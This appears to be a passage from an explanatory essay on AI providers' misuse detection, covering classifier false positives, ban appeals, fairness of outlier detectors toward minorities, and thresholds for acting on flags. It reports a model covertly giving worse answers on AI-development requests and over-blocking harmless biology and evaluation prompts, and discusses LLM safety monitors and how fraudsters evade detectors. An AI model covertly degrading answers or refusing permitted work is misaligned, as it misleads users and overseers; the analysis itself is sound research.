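When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier redirected almost all questions about biology to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company feared Fable 5 could help someone make a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company accepted that the classifier would also redirect many harmless questions.

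In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. The figure doesn't show what share of the requests still sent to the weaker model are sent there by mistake. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that professional biologists therefore could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

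A user can also set off these safeguards with text that someone else wrote. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. It warns people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent model switching. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations that test AI models could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

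At first, users couldn't always tell that this had happened. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page safety document saying that the model would give worse answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling users. A researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the model or her own question, and would have had no reason to complain about a false flag. Anthropic seems to have changed course, since its help page now lists such requests among those where users are meant to see the switch.

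OpenAI's safeguards have caused similar problems for programmers. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes dozens of reported false positives in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sent requests flagged as suspicious to a model with weaker hacking skills, and after repeated flags, OpenAI could redirect all of a user's requests. The reports are user complaints, so they don't give a false positive rate, but OpenAI accepts that false positives occur.

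Flagging one person can also affect their colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business builds OpenAI's models into its own software without giving each user a separate identifier, one user's suspicious activity may cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only that user, after warnings and human review.

### Verified access

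The companies' main remedy for professionals is verified access, which loosens safeguards for people who prove who they are and what work they do. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. At the time, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, its most capable hacking model. Anthropic has since set up verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

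Verifying credentials makes sense for a hospital virologist, who can document the ordinary reason for her unusual requests. It helps less when a user has no recognised employer. According to OpenAI's help page, biologists must belong to an approved organisation, and approval is not automatic. A self-taught security researcher, or a student in a country with few such organisations, may be just as honest but have less proof to offer.

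Credentials don't prove good intentions either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. According to Anthropic, researchers had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work. Their scientific training was apparently real, and individual requests could look legitimate.

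Verification would not help the believer much, because no institution certifies that a person prefers old-fashioned forms of address. If the writing assistant flagged her for rare preferences, she would have no obvious document to send.

### How often bans are reversed

Anthropic publishes how many banned users appeal and how many bans it overturns, with a report for each half-year from the second half of 2024 through the first half of 2026.

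| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the first of these periods and 11.4 million in the last. There were a little over 3 appeals per 100 bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than doubled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or become more willing to admit them.

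The 42,000 reversals equal about 0.4% of the 11.4 million accounts banned in that half-year, but this is not the false positive rate, because it is a share of banned accounts rather than of innocent users. It also leaves out people who were wrongly banned and didn't appeal, or who appealed and lost. Many of the banned accounts may have belonged to automated networks that would never appeal, which would make the percentage lower than it would be for real customers alone. Anthropic gives no breakdown by language, religion or any other group, so the figures can't show whether minorities fared worse.

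### A dangerous user whom OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police, according to the broadcaster DW.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that automated software detected the account in June 2025 and staff then reviewed it. They decided that it broke OpenAI's usage rules but did not show the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before contacting the police. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation recounted in The Standard, about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some thought the posts pointed to real violence.

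The classifier and the reviewers had therefore both identified the right person. The process failed at the decision not to go further, and a better outlier score would not have changed that decision. OpenAI did make one detection error. Its system for catching banned users who return missed the attacker's second account, which the company learned about only after the police released the attacker's name.

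O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, partly because people planning violence may not tell a chatbot their target, method and timing. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, because that would have depended on what the police found and did.

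Reporting more people can also do harm. The law firm Edelson, which has criticised OpenAI over the case, notes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that the company had defended its caution by saying that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person. Even after eight deaths, that concern is reasonable if most of the people who write such things are novelists, angry teenagers or people frightened by their own thoughts. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's statement in April gives the numbers needed to judge where the threshold should be, which are how many other users OpenAI had banned for similar conversations and how many of them went on to hurt anyone.

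## Can outlier detection be made fair to minorities?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they search mainly for forbidden conduct. An outlier detector would instead score users by rarity, which tends to give members of small groups higher scores even when they break the rules no more often than anyone else. Researchers have been designing detectors to correct this since 2020. Some of the corrections work, but nearly all need a record of who belongs to which group.

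### Why small groups get higher scores

Many detectors learn a compact summary of the data and give high scores to people whom the summary describes badly. Shekhar and colleagues use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each person's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. The outlier score is the squared error:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *G*(*x*)‖²

Here *x* is the record and *G*(*x*) is the rebuilt version. Training minimizes the total error over everybody, so a mistake about a large group adds more to the total than the same mistake about a small one.

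The effect appears even with a summary as simple as one number for everyone. In this invented example, everyone in group A is at 0 on some scale of taste and everyone in group B is at 4. The number with the smallest total squared error is the overall average.

| Group B's share of users | Best single number | Score of each A member | Score of each B member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 12.96 |
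| 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 15.84 |

Only the relative sizes of the groups change from one row to the next, not anyone's tastes, as in the simulation by Shekhar and his co-authors.

Deleting the group label would not change the table, because the calculation never used it. Shekhar and his co-authors add that each additional feature partly revealing the group, such as a zip code, gives the minority another way to stand out.

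A stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. If both groups' scores follow bell curves and the minority's average is one standard deviation higher, a cut-off one standard deviation above the majority's average flags the minority about 3 times as often. Raising the cut-off to three standard deviations flags far fewer people in both groups, but it flags the minority about 17 times as often. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) found the same pattern in census data, using a system that raises an alert when a person matches enough attributes. The most exposed group's alert rate was about 4 times that of the least exposed group when an alert required three matches, and 107 times when it required seven.

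Group size is only part of the explanation, at least for photographs. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* reports 222 tests of two kinds of detector on 111 tags, such as "beard" or "eyeglasses". In more than 70% of the tests, the detector flagged people with and without the tag at rates that differed by less than 20%. Of four possible causes, group size correlated least with unfairness, and how hard a group's pictures were to compress correlated most. One detector flagged people with beards 3.2 times as often as others in one photo collection, but in the other three combinations of detector and collection the difference was under 30%. So a company can't assume that a detector that treated a group fairly on one dataset will do so on another.

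### Five requirements

Shekhar and his co-authors list five things a fair detector should ideally do. In the formulas, *Y* = 1 means a person is a case the detector should find, *O* = 1 means the detector flags the person, *X* is the person's features, and *G* is the person's group, either *a* or *b*.

1. Do better than random selection: *P*(*Y* = 1 | *O* = 1) > *P*(*Y* = 1).
2. Make decisions without the group label: *P*(*O* = 1 | *X*) = *P*(*O* = 1 | *X*, *G*).
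3. Flag the same share of each group: *P*(*O* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = *P*(*O* = 1 | *G* = *b*).
4. Find the same share of each group's true cases: *P*(*O* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*) = *P*(*O* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *b*).
5. Preserve each group's base rate among the people flagged: *P*(*Y* = 1 | *O* = 1, *G*) = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *G*).

A detector can easily flag two groups at equal rates and still work poorly. It could pick people at random from both groups, or find true cases in one group and pick people at random from the other. Shekhar and his co-authors call the second kind of detector lazy, and the fourth requirement rules it out. The fifth requirement exists because companies may train their next detector on the people they have flagged.

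No detector can meet the first, third and fifth requirements together. Overall precision is an average of the two groups' precisions, weighted by each group's share of the flags. If the flag rates are equal, each group's share of the flags is the same as its share of the population, so:

precision = *P*(*a*) × *P*(*Y* = 1 | *O* = 1, *a*) + *P*(*b*) × *P*(*Y* = 1 | *O* = 1, *b*)

base rate = *P*(*a*) × *P*(*Y* = 1 | *a*) + *P*(*b*) × *P*(*Y* = 1 | *b*)

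Both lines use the same weights. Under the first requirement, the first total must be larger than the second. Precision must therefore be higher than the base rate in at least one group, which violates the fifth requirement.

Shekhar and his co-authors drop the fifth requirement, which seems a small loss. A detector could meet both the first and fifth requirements only by flagging more people from the group with the higher base rate and choosing among its members no better than chance, which would be pure group profiling. The conflict matters mainly if a company treats the people it flagged as typical of their groups. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, that mistake would make malicious users look 23 times as common as they are.

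### How FairOD works

FairOD, the detector that Shekhar and his co-authors built, adds two penalties to the autoencoder's usual training objective:

*L* = *α* × (reconstruction error) + (1 − *α*) × |correlation between score and group| + *γ* × (ranking penalty)

The settings *α* and *γ* set the weight of each part. The correlation term pushes the two groups towards equal flag rates. The ranking penalty discourages changes to the order in which an ordinary detector ranks the members of each group, especially near the top. It is a proxy for the fourth requirement, which can't be checked without knowing who the true cases are. The detector uses the group label in training but not when scoring a new person.

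The researchers tested FairOD on six datasets in which the smaller group made up about a fifth of the records.

| Dataset | Smaller group | Ordinary detector's flag rates (larger, smaller group) | FairOD's flag rates (larger, smaller group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First synthetic set | Simulated | 2.6%, 12.8% | 5.0%, 5.0% |
| Second synthetic set | Simulated | 3.6%, 8.1% | 5.0%, 5.0% |
| Census incomes | Women | 3.6%, 4.3% | 5.0%, 5.1% |
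| Credit card customers | Aged 25 or under | 4.5%, 6.4% | 4.7%, 6.6% |
| Tweets | Probable African American English | 3.7%, 10.2% | 4.9%, 5.3% |
| Web advertisements | Assigned at random | 2.9%, 3.2% | 5.0%, 5.0% |

The flag rates became nearly equal on every dataset except the credit card one, where the gap hardly changed. Accuracy did not drop much, and making a detector fairer can also improve it. On the first synthetic set, the AUC for the smaller group rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

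Equal flag rates don't guarantee accurate flags. On the tweet dataset, where the true cases were abusive tweets, FairOD flagged the two groups at similar rates, but its AUC was about 0.57 for both, not much better than guessing.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, found a similar weakness using images of handwritten digits from two collections, one much larger than the other. Only 152 of the 1,200 images that FairOD flagged were true anomalies. Their method, FairAD, found 877. It gives the smaller group's errors more weight in training and brings the two groups' compressed records closer together. Handwritten digits are very different from people's preferences, but FairAD's advantage is large enough to take seriously.

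Equal flag rates would still be an improvement for the believer. The ordinary detector in the first example flagged 15 of the 50 members of her community. At an equal rate of 1%, it would flag one or none. But the ranking penalty would leave the community's most unusual member at the top of its list, whether or not that person had done anything wrong.

### Correcting the distances

P and Abraham had taken a different approach a year earlier. They started from the local outlier factor, or LOF, which compares how crowded the data are around a person with how crowded they are around that person's *k* nearest neighbours. A score near 1 is ordinary, and a higher score means the person is more isolated than the neighbours are. Their version, FairLOF, adjusts the distance to a person's neighbours:

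corrected distance = distance × (1 − *λ* × *W* × *D* × *V*)

*V* is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, and *D* is the share of the whole dataset that belongs to the person's own group. *W* increases the more ordinary LOF misrepresents the largest group, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. If ordinary LOF flags too many people from the largest group, the correction lengthens distances instead.

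The researchers included *D* because almost all the neighbours of people in tiny groups come from other groups, so these people would otherwise get very large corrections. But *D* also means that the method helps the smallest groups least. The believers make up 0.5% of users, and *W* is below 2 when religion is the only label. Even at full strength, the correction would change their distances by less than 1%.

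On four datasets, P and Abraham adjusted *λ* until FairLOF's list of outliers overlapped with ordinary LOF's by about 90%. The difference between the mix of groups on the list and in the whole dataset then fell by an average of 30%. They had no labels for true outliers, so these results don't show whether FairLOF was any better at finding them.

FairLOF also needs the group label whenever it scores someone, and Shekhar and his co-authors point out that this is illegal in some settings, such as housing and employment. P and Abraham describe a simpler method for cases with a single label, which ranks each group separately and takes the top few from each. This method works poorly with many labels. For example, 200 nationalities and 10 ethnicities make 2,000 combinations, and a company with time for a few hundred reviews would never flag anyone from most of them.

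### Other causes of unfairness

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested four detectors, including FairOD, on simulated data. They began with two equal groups of 1,000 people and introduced one problem at a time.

Shrinking one group made an isolation forest and an ordinary autoencoder flag too many of its members. Local outlier factor (LOF) flagged too few, because the small group's true outliers were no longer much more isolated than its other members. FairOD treated both groups about equally.

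FairOD did worse on the next two tests. When the researchers removed some of one group's true outliers, every detector had lower precision for that group. When they broke one group into many small subgroups, LOF eventually flagged nobody from the other group. FairOD kept the overall flag rates closer together, but it still flagged more innocent people from the fragmented group.

This can happen even when the data are accurate, because real groups differ in how varied they are. The researchers mention the 2011 "Nymwars", when Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block users with uncommon names because they assumed the names were fake. They suggest that such a rule could discriminate against people from Africa, where first names vary a great deal.

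### Newer detectors

Some detectors aim for equal average scores across groups. *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) combines the scores of several detectors in a way that narrows the gap between groups' averages, and *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) penalizes that gap during training. But groups can have equal averages and very different flag rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 2, while 90% of group B score 1 and the other 10% score 11. Both averages are 2, but a cut-off of 3 would flag nobody in A and 10% of B.

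Liu and his co-authors also offer a version that compares individuals, penalising different scores for similar people from different groups. This could help someone whose only unusual feature is their group, but the believer's preferences are unusual too, so the majority may include no one similar to compare her with.

In *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) present DECAF-GAD, a method for detecting anomalies in networks of connected accounts. It splits each account's compressed record into a part that should contain no information about the account's group and a part that may contain some. Training aims to stop a separate component from predicting the group from the first part. The method also flips each account's group label and penalises changes in the result. They report that fairness improves while detection remains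 competitive.

*Facility Location and k-Median with Fair Outliers* (2025) studies clustering methods that set some records aside as outliers, and adds a requirement that they set aside the same share of each group. On a measure where 1 means equal treatment, ordinary methods scored as high as 2 on bank data and 13 on synthetic data. The fair method stayed close to 1 without a large loss in cluster quality.

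All four methods still need someone to label the groups, and DECAF-GAD allows only two.

### When equal flag rates are unfair

Shekhar and his co-authors prepared their data so that 5% of each group were true cases. With different base rates, equal flag rates can harm the group that behaves better. In the next invented example, groups A and B have 10,000 members each, with 500 malicious users in A and 100 in B. The company has time to review 674 people. (The second pair of rows assumes that scores follow bell curves.)

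| Rule and group | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off, group A | 400 | 95 | 1.0% |
| Same cut-off, group B | 80 | 99 | 1.0% |
| Equal flag rates, group A | 315 | 22 | 0.2% |
| Equal flag rates, group B | 89 | 248 | 2.5% |

Flagging both groups at the same rate catches 76 fewer malicious users and flags 76 more innocent ones. It also makes an innocent member of B about 11 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of A, although B has a fifth as many malicious users.

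The single cut-off isn't fair in every sense either. It finds 80% of malicious users and flags 1% of innocent ones in both groups, but its precision is 81% in A and 45% in B. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) cites proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect detector can't have both equal precision and equal error rates.

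P and Abraham argue that the inconvenience of being an outlier should fall on groups in proportion to their size, even where base rates differ, because people don't choose their ethnicity or sex. That is reasonable when groups look different only because of the data, or when a flag leads only to a brief review. But dividing the burden by group size doesn't spread it equally among innocent people, who are the ones harmed by wrongful bans.

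A company usually won't know which situation it is in, because without confirmed cases it can't measure each group's base rate or the share of its true cases that were found. Designers equalise flag rates partly because those rates are visible to them. Reviewing a random sample from each group would give better information, though at a base rate of 0.2% a sample of 1,000 people would contain only about two malicious users.

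### Minorities without a label

The writing assistant has no record of the believer's religion, and no standard demographic category covers people who want every answer in rhyming couplets. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reviews ways to handle missing group labels. A service that knows some people's groups can train software to estimate the rest, but one such approach fails when too many labels are missing.

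An estimate doesn't have to be certain to be useful in checking a detector. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) counts each person as a fraction of a group member:

group's false flag rate = Σ (probability of membership × wrongly flagged) / Σ (probability of membership)

The variable "wrongly flagged" equals 1 for an innocent person whom the system flagged and 0 for everyone else. If three wrongly flagged people have a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of belonging to a group, they count as 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.5 wrongly flagged members. But somebody still has to name the group before anyone can estimate who belongs to it.

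Other fairness methods don't use groups. They train a model to do better for the people it serves worst, which can work when there are correct answers to train on. An outlier detector has only its own errors in reconstructing people's data, and the people whose data it reconstructs worst include both the believer with rare preferences and the fraudster. If it were trained to reconstruct everyone's data well, it would flag neither of them.

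Viewpoint minorities are a harder problem than missing records. FairOD can protect a religious minority because religion is separate from preferences, so it can equalise flag rates across religions and still flag unusual preferences within each one. But a viewpoint minority is defined by its preferences. Equalising flag rates across every group of people who share a taste would mean flagging people regardless of their tastes, and the detector would again be picking people at random. A company can exempt specific tastes it has decided are harmless, but it can't protect all rare tastes and also treat rare tastes as grounds for suspicion.

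### Looking for groups that nobody named

An auditor can search for badly treated groups after the detector has run. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) describes a search through every group defined by a combination of recorded attributes, such as black women. The search can't look for groups defined by attributes that nobody recorded. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that doesn't need demographic data. The tool uses part of the data to find clusters of people for whom the system performs differently, then tests on the rest whether the differences are real.

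*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports larger performance gaps between patient groups found this way than between groups defined by recorded information. In one group found this way, the AI identified 98% of the patients who had enlarged hearts but correctly cleared fewer than 2% of those who did not.

Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. If an auditor tests 200 clusters that the detector treats identically, and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about ten clusters will seem to be treated unfairly. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) corrects for this with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by their probability of occurring by chance, lowest first, and compares the *i*th of *m* results with a threshold of 5% × *i*/*m*. If the detector were biased against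 only one of the 200 clusters, that cluster's result would need a probability below 0.025%. If the usual rate of wrongful flags were 1%, fifteen wrongly flagged believers out of fifty would easily meet that threshold, but two out of fifty would not.

Auditors of a rarity detector also have to check what the flagged people did, because the detector will, by design, flag a large share of users in clusters with rare tastes.

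*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) suggests collecting reports from people who believe a system has harmed them, and checking whether any group has an unusually high rate of harm. This could reveal a group the company had never considered. But people can't report a flag they don't know about, and malicious users can file reports too.

### Scoring people within their own cluster

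Both Ding and her co-authors and *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* suggest that detectors based on clustering might protect subgroups that have no label. The software would sort users by their preferences and compare each one with similar users instead of with everybody. One existing formula divides a person's squared distance from the centre of the nearest cluster by that of the cluster's furthest member:

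*s*(*x*) = ‖*φ*(*x*) − *c*‖² / (largest such value in the cluster)

Here *φ*(*x*) is the compressed profile and *c* is the cluster's centre. If the believers had their own cluster, most of them would no longer stand out. But the furthest member would always score 1, even if all fifty had nearly identical tastes, so a company would also need to consider the actual distance.

If a gang opens sixty accounts to write fraudulent letters, and the accounts all prefer the same kind of draft, they form a cluster too.

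| User | Compared with everybody | Compared with the nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Believer, one of fifty | Unusual | Ordinary |
| Gang's account, one of sixty | Unusual | Ordinary |
| Fraudster working alone | Unusual | Unusual |
| The only user who wants rhyming couplets | Unusual | Unusual |

Comparing people only with others in their cluster protects anyone who behaves like enough other users, including dishonest users who behave alike. Using the clusters as the groups in FairOD, which aims to flag each group at the same rate, would have the same result. If that rate were 1%, a gang whose sixty accounts formed a cluster could expect fewer than one flag on average.

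Changing the minimum size of a cluster doesn't help. In LOF, the number of neighbours, *k*, roughly sets this minimum. Members of a close group with more than *k* people can all be each other's neighbours and look ordinary, while members of a smaller group have to take some neighbours from elsewhere and look isolated. The detector passes both the fifty believers and the gang's sixty fraudulent accounts if *k* is 40, and flags both if *k* is 70. If *k* is 55, it flags only the believers. At a *k* of 45, it would catch a gang with only forty accounts, but the gang could escape by opening six more, which is easier than recruiting new believers.

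NUTMEG's groups of raters had the same weakness, because accounts that told the same lie could pass as a community with a sincere opinion. To tell malicious accounts from sincere ones, the company needs evidence other than their preferences, such as when the accounts opened or what their letters say. This check can be quick. If 12 of the 50 accounts in a cluster were malicious, a review of ten chosen at random would miss all 12 less than 5% of the time. But a cleared cluster may not stay safe, because a fraudster who learned that the company trusted people with old-fashioned tastes could start choosing old-fashioned drafts.

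## What should happen to a user who is flagged?

A company rarely knows for certain whether a flagged user is malicious, so its response should depend on how likely malice is and how much harm a mistake would cause.

### How sure a company needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is malicious. Acting against a malicious user brings a benefit *B*, the harm that the action prevents. Acting against an innocent user has a cost *C*, which includes the harm to that user. On average the action gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it does more good than harm when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, or:

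*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If *C* and *B* are equal, the company must believe the user is more likely than not to be malicious before it acts. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct action does good, the company must be more than 90% sure. The table applies the rule to the writing assistant, using invented values for *C* and *B*.

| Action | Cost if the user is innocent | Benefit if the user is malicious | *p* must exceed |
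|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute check by staff | $5 | $495 | 1% |
| Refusing one letter | $50 | $200 | 20% |
| Permanent ban | $4,000 | $1,000 | 80% |

In the earlier example with a million users, a user with only a rare profile had a 2.3% chance of being malicious, which is enough only for the check. A user with only a conduct signal had a 33% chance, which is enough to refuse the letter too. A user with both had a 92% chance, which is enough for a ban, but the chance was only 48% if the conduct software misread the minority's style. A company that didn't know about the misreading would ban people when it had grounds only to refuse a letter.

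Passing the threshold shows only that an action is better than doing nothing. At a probability of 85%, a ban gains $250 on average, but a check gains $420. The check remains the better choice until the probability reaches about 89%, so there is good reason to start with mild responses.

The threshold for a ban also depends on what happens afterwards. If half of the banned fraudsters open new accounts, the benefit falls to $500 and the threshold rises to 89%. Appeals lower the threshold. If half of innocent users win an appeal, and winning reduces their loss to $400, the average cost is $2,200 and the threshold is 69%. A company whose appeals rarely work therefore needs stronger evidence before it bans anyone.

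A mistake also harms some users more than others. Someone who writes advertising slogans can switch to a rival assistant in an afternoon, but a speaker of a small language may have no alternative. Several mistakes within a small group can also harm its other members. If the company banned 15 of the 50 believers, some of the others might leave or start hiding their tastes. An average value of *C* would understate that harm.

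### When the possible harm is enormous

Suppose a company fears that a user might make a biological weapon and cause $1 trillion of harm. If it counts the full $1 trillion as the benefit of a $4,000 ban, the threshold for banning someone falls to a 4 in a billion chance of misuse. The company can't be that sure of anyone's innocence, so the rule would seem to justify banning every user, including those with ordinary tastes.

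The mistake is to assume that every malicious user would succeed and that a ban would always stop them. The benefit should be:

*B* = harm × probability that the user would otherwise cause it × probability that the action prevents it

Suppose a ban has a 10% chance of preventing the attack. If one malicious user in a million would otherwise succeed, *B* is $100,000 and the threshold is about 4%. If only one in a billion would, *B* is $100 and the threshold is about 98%. The decision depends almost entirely on a malicious user's chance of success, which few people could estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

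A small chance of catastrophe can be a good reason to act on weaker evidence. But the company should state its estimate of that chance and check whether a different estimate would change the decision. It should also count the good that banning innocent users would prevent, since a ban on a vaccine researcher could itself lead to deaths.

### Limits that apply to everyone

If a possible catastrophe would justify acting against nearly anyone, the company doesn't need to single out people with rare preferences, because it can withhold the dangerous information from all users. Suppose stopping the one would-be attacker among a million users is worth $100,000. If 1,000 people ask for that information and the limit costs each of them $50, it costs $50,000 in total and is worth having. Blocking all 20,000 people who ask about biology would cost $1 million at the same $50 each, which is more than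 the benefit.

Anthropic's biology safeguards blocked far fewer harmless questions after the company narrowed them. Verified access can exempt some of the professionals whom narrower safeguards still block.

This kind of limit applies equally to the believer and everyone else, but it works only when the content itself is dangerous. It can't catch the fraudster, because each of his forty letters looks harmless by itself.

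### What rarity can justify

In this example, a check is justified if the chance of malice is at least 1%, so even a weak signal can be enough. But the $5 cost covers little more than staff time. If the believer's discomfort at a stranger reading her letters to her elders adds $20, the threshold rises to 4.8%. The 2.3% chance implied by rarity alone is then too low to justify even a check. The company could lower the cost by showing staff a summary without private details before they decide whether to read the letters.

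Requiring a conduct signal before any penalty would lose very little. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, a likelihood ratio of about 250 is needed to justify refusing a letter, and about 4,000 to justify a ban. The rare profile's ratio was 23, too low for either, while the conduct signal's was 500, enough for a refusal but not a ban. Canale's simulation also supported rules about conduct over outlier detection. Requiring a conduct signal protects the believer only if her unusual style doesn't itself trigger that signal.

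Sometimes the company can ask the flagged user what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* suggests that a system unsure of what a user wants should ask for clarification instead of guessing. Asking could help the assistant understand why a letter sounds so formal, but it is less useful for catching fraudsters, because they can lie.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

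Human review helps only if reviewers reject some of the detector's flags. In the first example, the detector flagged 95 innocent users. Reviewers who judged each case for themselves and were wrong 4% of the time would confirm about four of those flags. If they accepted half of the flags without checking and judged the rest as before, they would confirm about 49.

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a flight simulation in which some students had a computer aid and others did not. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though other instruments contradicted them.

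Experienced staff may do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the families, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. A moderator who sees only an outlier score has nothing to check it against.

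Deference may also affect groups unequally. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people online to predict defendants' behaviour. Seeing a risk score raised participants' estimates of risk for black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. Such an effect could be invisible in an average over all defendants.

If reviewers confirm nearly every flag, either the detector is very accurate or the reviewers aren't really checking. A company can test its reviewers by mixing accounts known to be harmless into the queue and counting how many they confirm as misuse. It can also have reviewers judge a user's conduct before they see the detector's score.

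### Notice and appeal

A notice that describes what the user did lets her challenge the evidence. If the company writes that she requested letters written as if from forty banks, she can reply that she trains bank staff to recognise fraud. She can't dispute a notice that says only that few people share her preferences, because that is true. A company that can't name anything the user did probably shouldn't penalise her.

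Detailed notices may help fraudsters avoid detection next time. The company can reduce this risk by describing the conduct without explaining how its software found it. It might also delay a notice while it investigates a group of accounts, though an indefinite delay would leave an innocent person with no way to respond.

Appeals correct some mistakes, but few banned users appeal. Anthropic received about three appeals for every 100 bans, so a company can't rely on appeals to find most of its errors.

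*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes letting users see, correct, delete or reset their preference profiles. It favours profiles that people can read over opaque lists of numbers. These controls would help the believer correct a mistaken profile, but a fraudster could use them to make himself look typical. If the company kept its record of conduct separate from the profile, he couldn't use them to erase his forty letters.

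### Guaranteeing a false alarm rate

A company can set a detector's threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study monitors that score a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm when the safety score first falls below a threshold. They monitor outputs rather than users, but the same method could set the threshold for a detector that flags people:

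1. Collect *n* examples that reviewers have confirmed are harmless.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of them would set off an alarm. Call this number *k*.
3. Use the most sensitive threshold for which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than the target rate.

With 999 harmless examples and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold can flag at most nine of those examples, since (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) is 1%. The rule works because, if we rank a new harmless case with the examples from most to least suspicious, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, and it is flagged only if it lands in the top ten.

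To meet a 1% target, the company needs at least 99 harmless examples, because with fewer the formula gives more than 1% even when *k* is zero. The guarantee is also an average over the sets of examples the company might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms. A stricter version limits that risk. To be 95% confident of staying below 1%, the company would need at least 299 harmless examples, none of which set off an alarm.

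In tests on two datasets of harmful and harmless exchanges, Schirmer and colleagues found that false alarms stayed within the chosen limits, but the share of harmful exchanges the monitors caught varied much more. On one dataset, some monitors caught nearly all of them using a classifier trained for the task. On the other, which contained deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, a general safety classifier caught fewer than 80%. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't make a poor signal useful, since a detector that flagged 1% of people at random would also satisfy it.

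A guarantee that holds overall may not hold for each group. The detector in the first example stayed within a 1% limit even though it flagged 30% of the believers.

The company could set a separate threshold for the believers, but a sample of fifty harmless members would be too small to guarantee that at most 1% of harmless believers are flagged. The lowest rate it could guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%, and only with a threshold that flagged none of the fifty. Taking twenty conversations from each member wouldn't solve this, because one person's conversations resemble each other. A separate threshold, like equal flag rates, requires the company to know who belongs to the group.

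The method assumes that future cases come from the same population as the examples. If a new religious community joined the service next month, the old threshold might flag most of its members. The false alarm rate also depends on whether the company counts conversations or users. With a false alarm rate of 1% per conversation, someone who has 100 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, and the same unusual people would set off the alarm repeatedly.

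### European law in late 2026

Several EU laws limit what a company may do with a flag, but they don't all clearly apply to chatbots.

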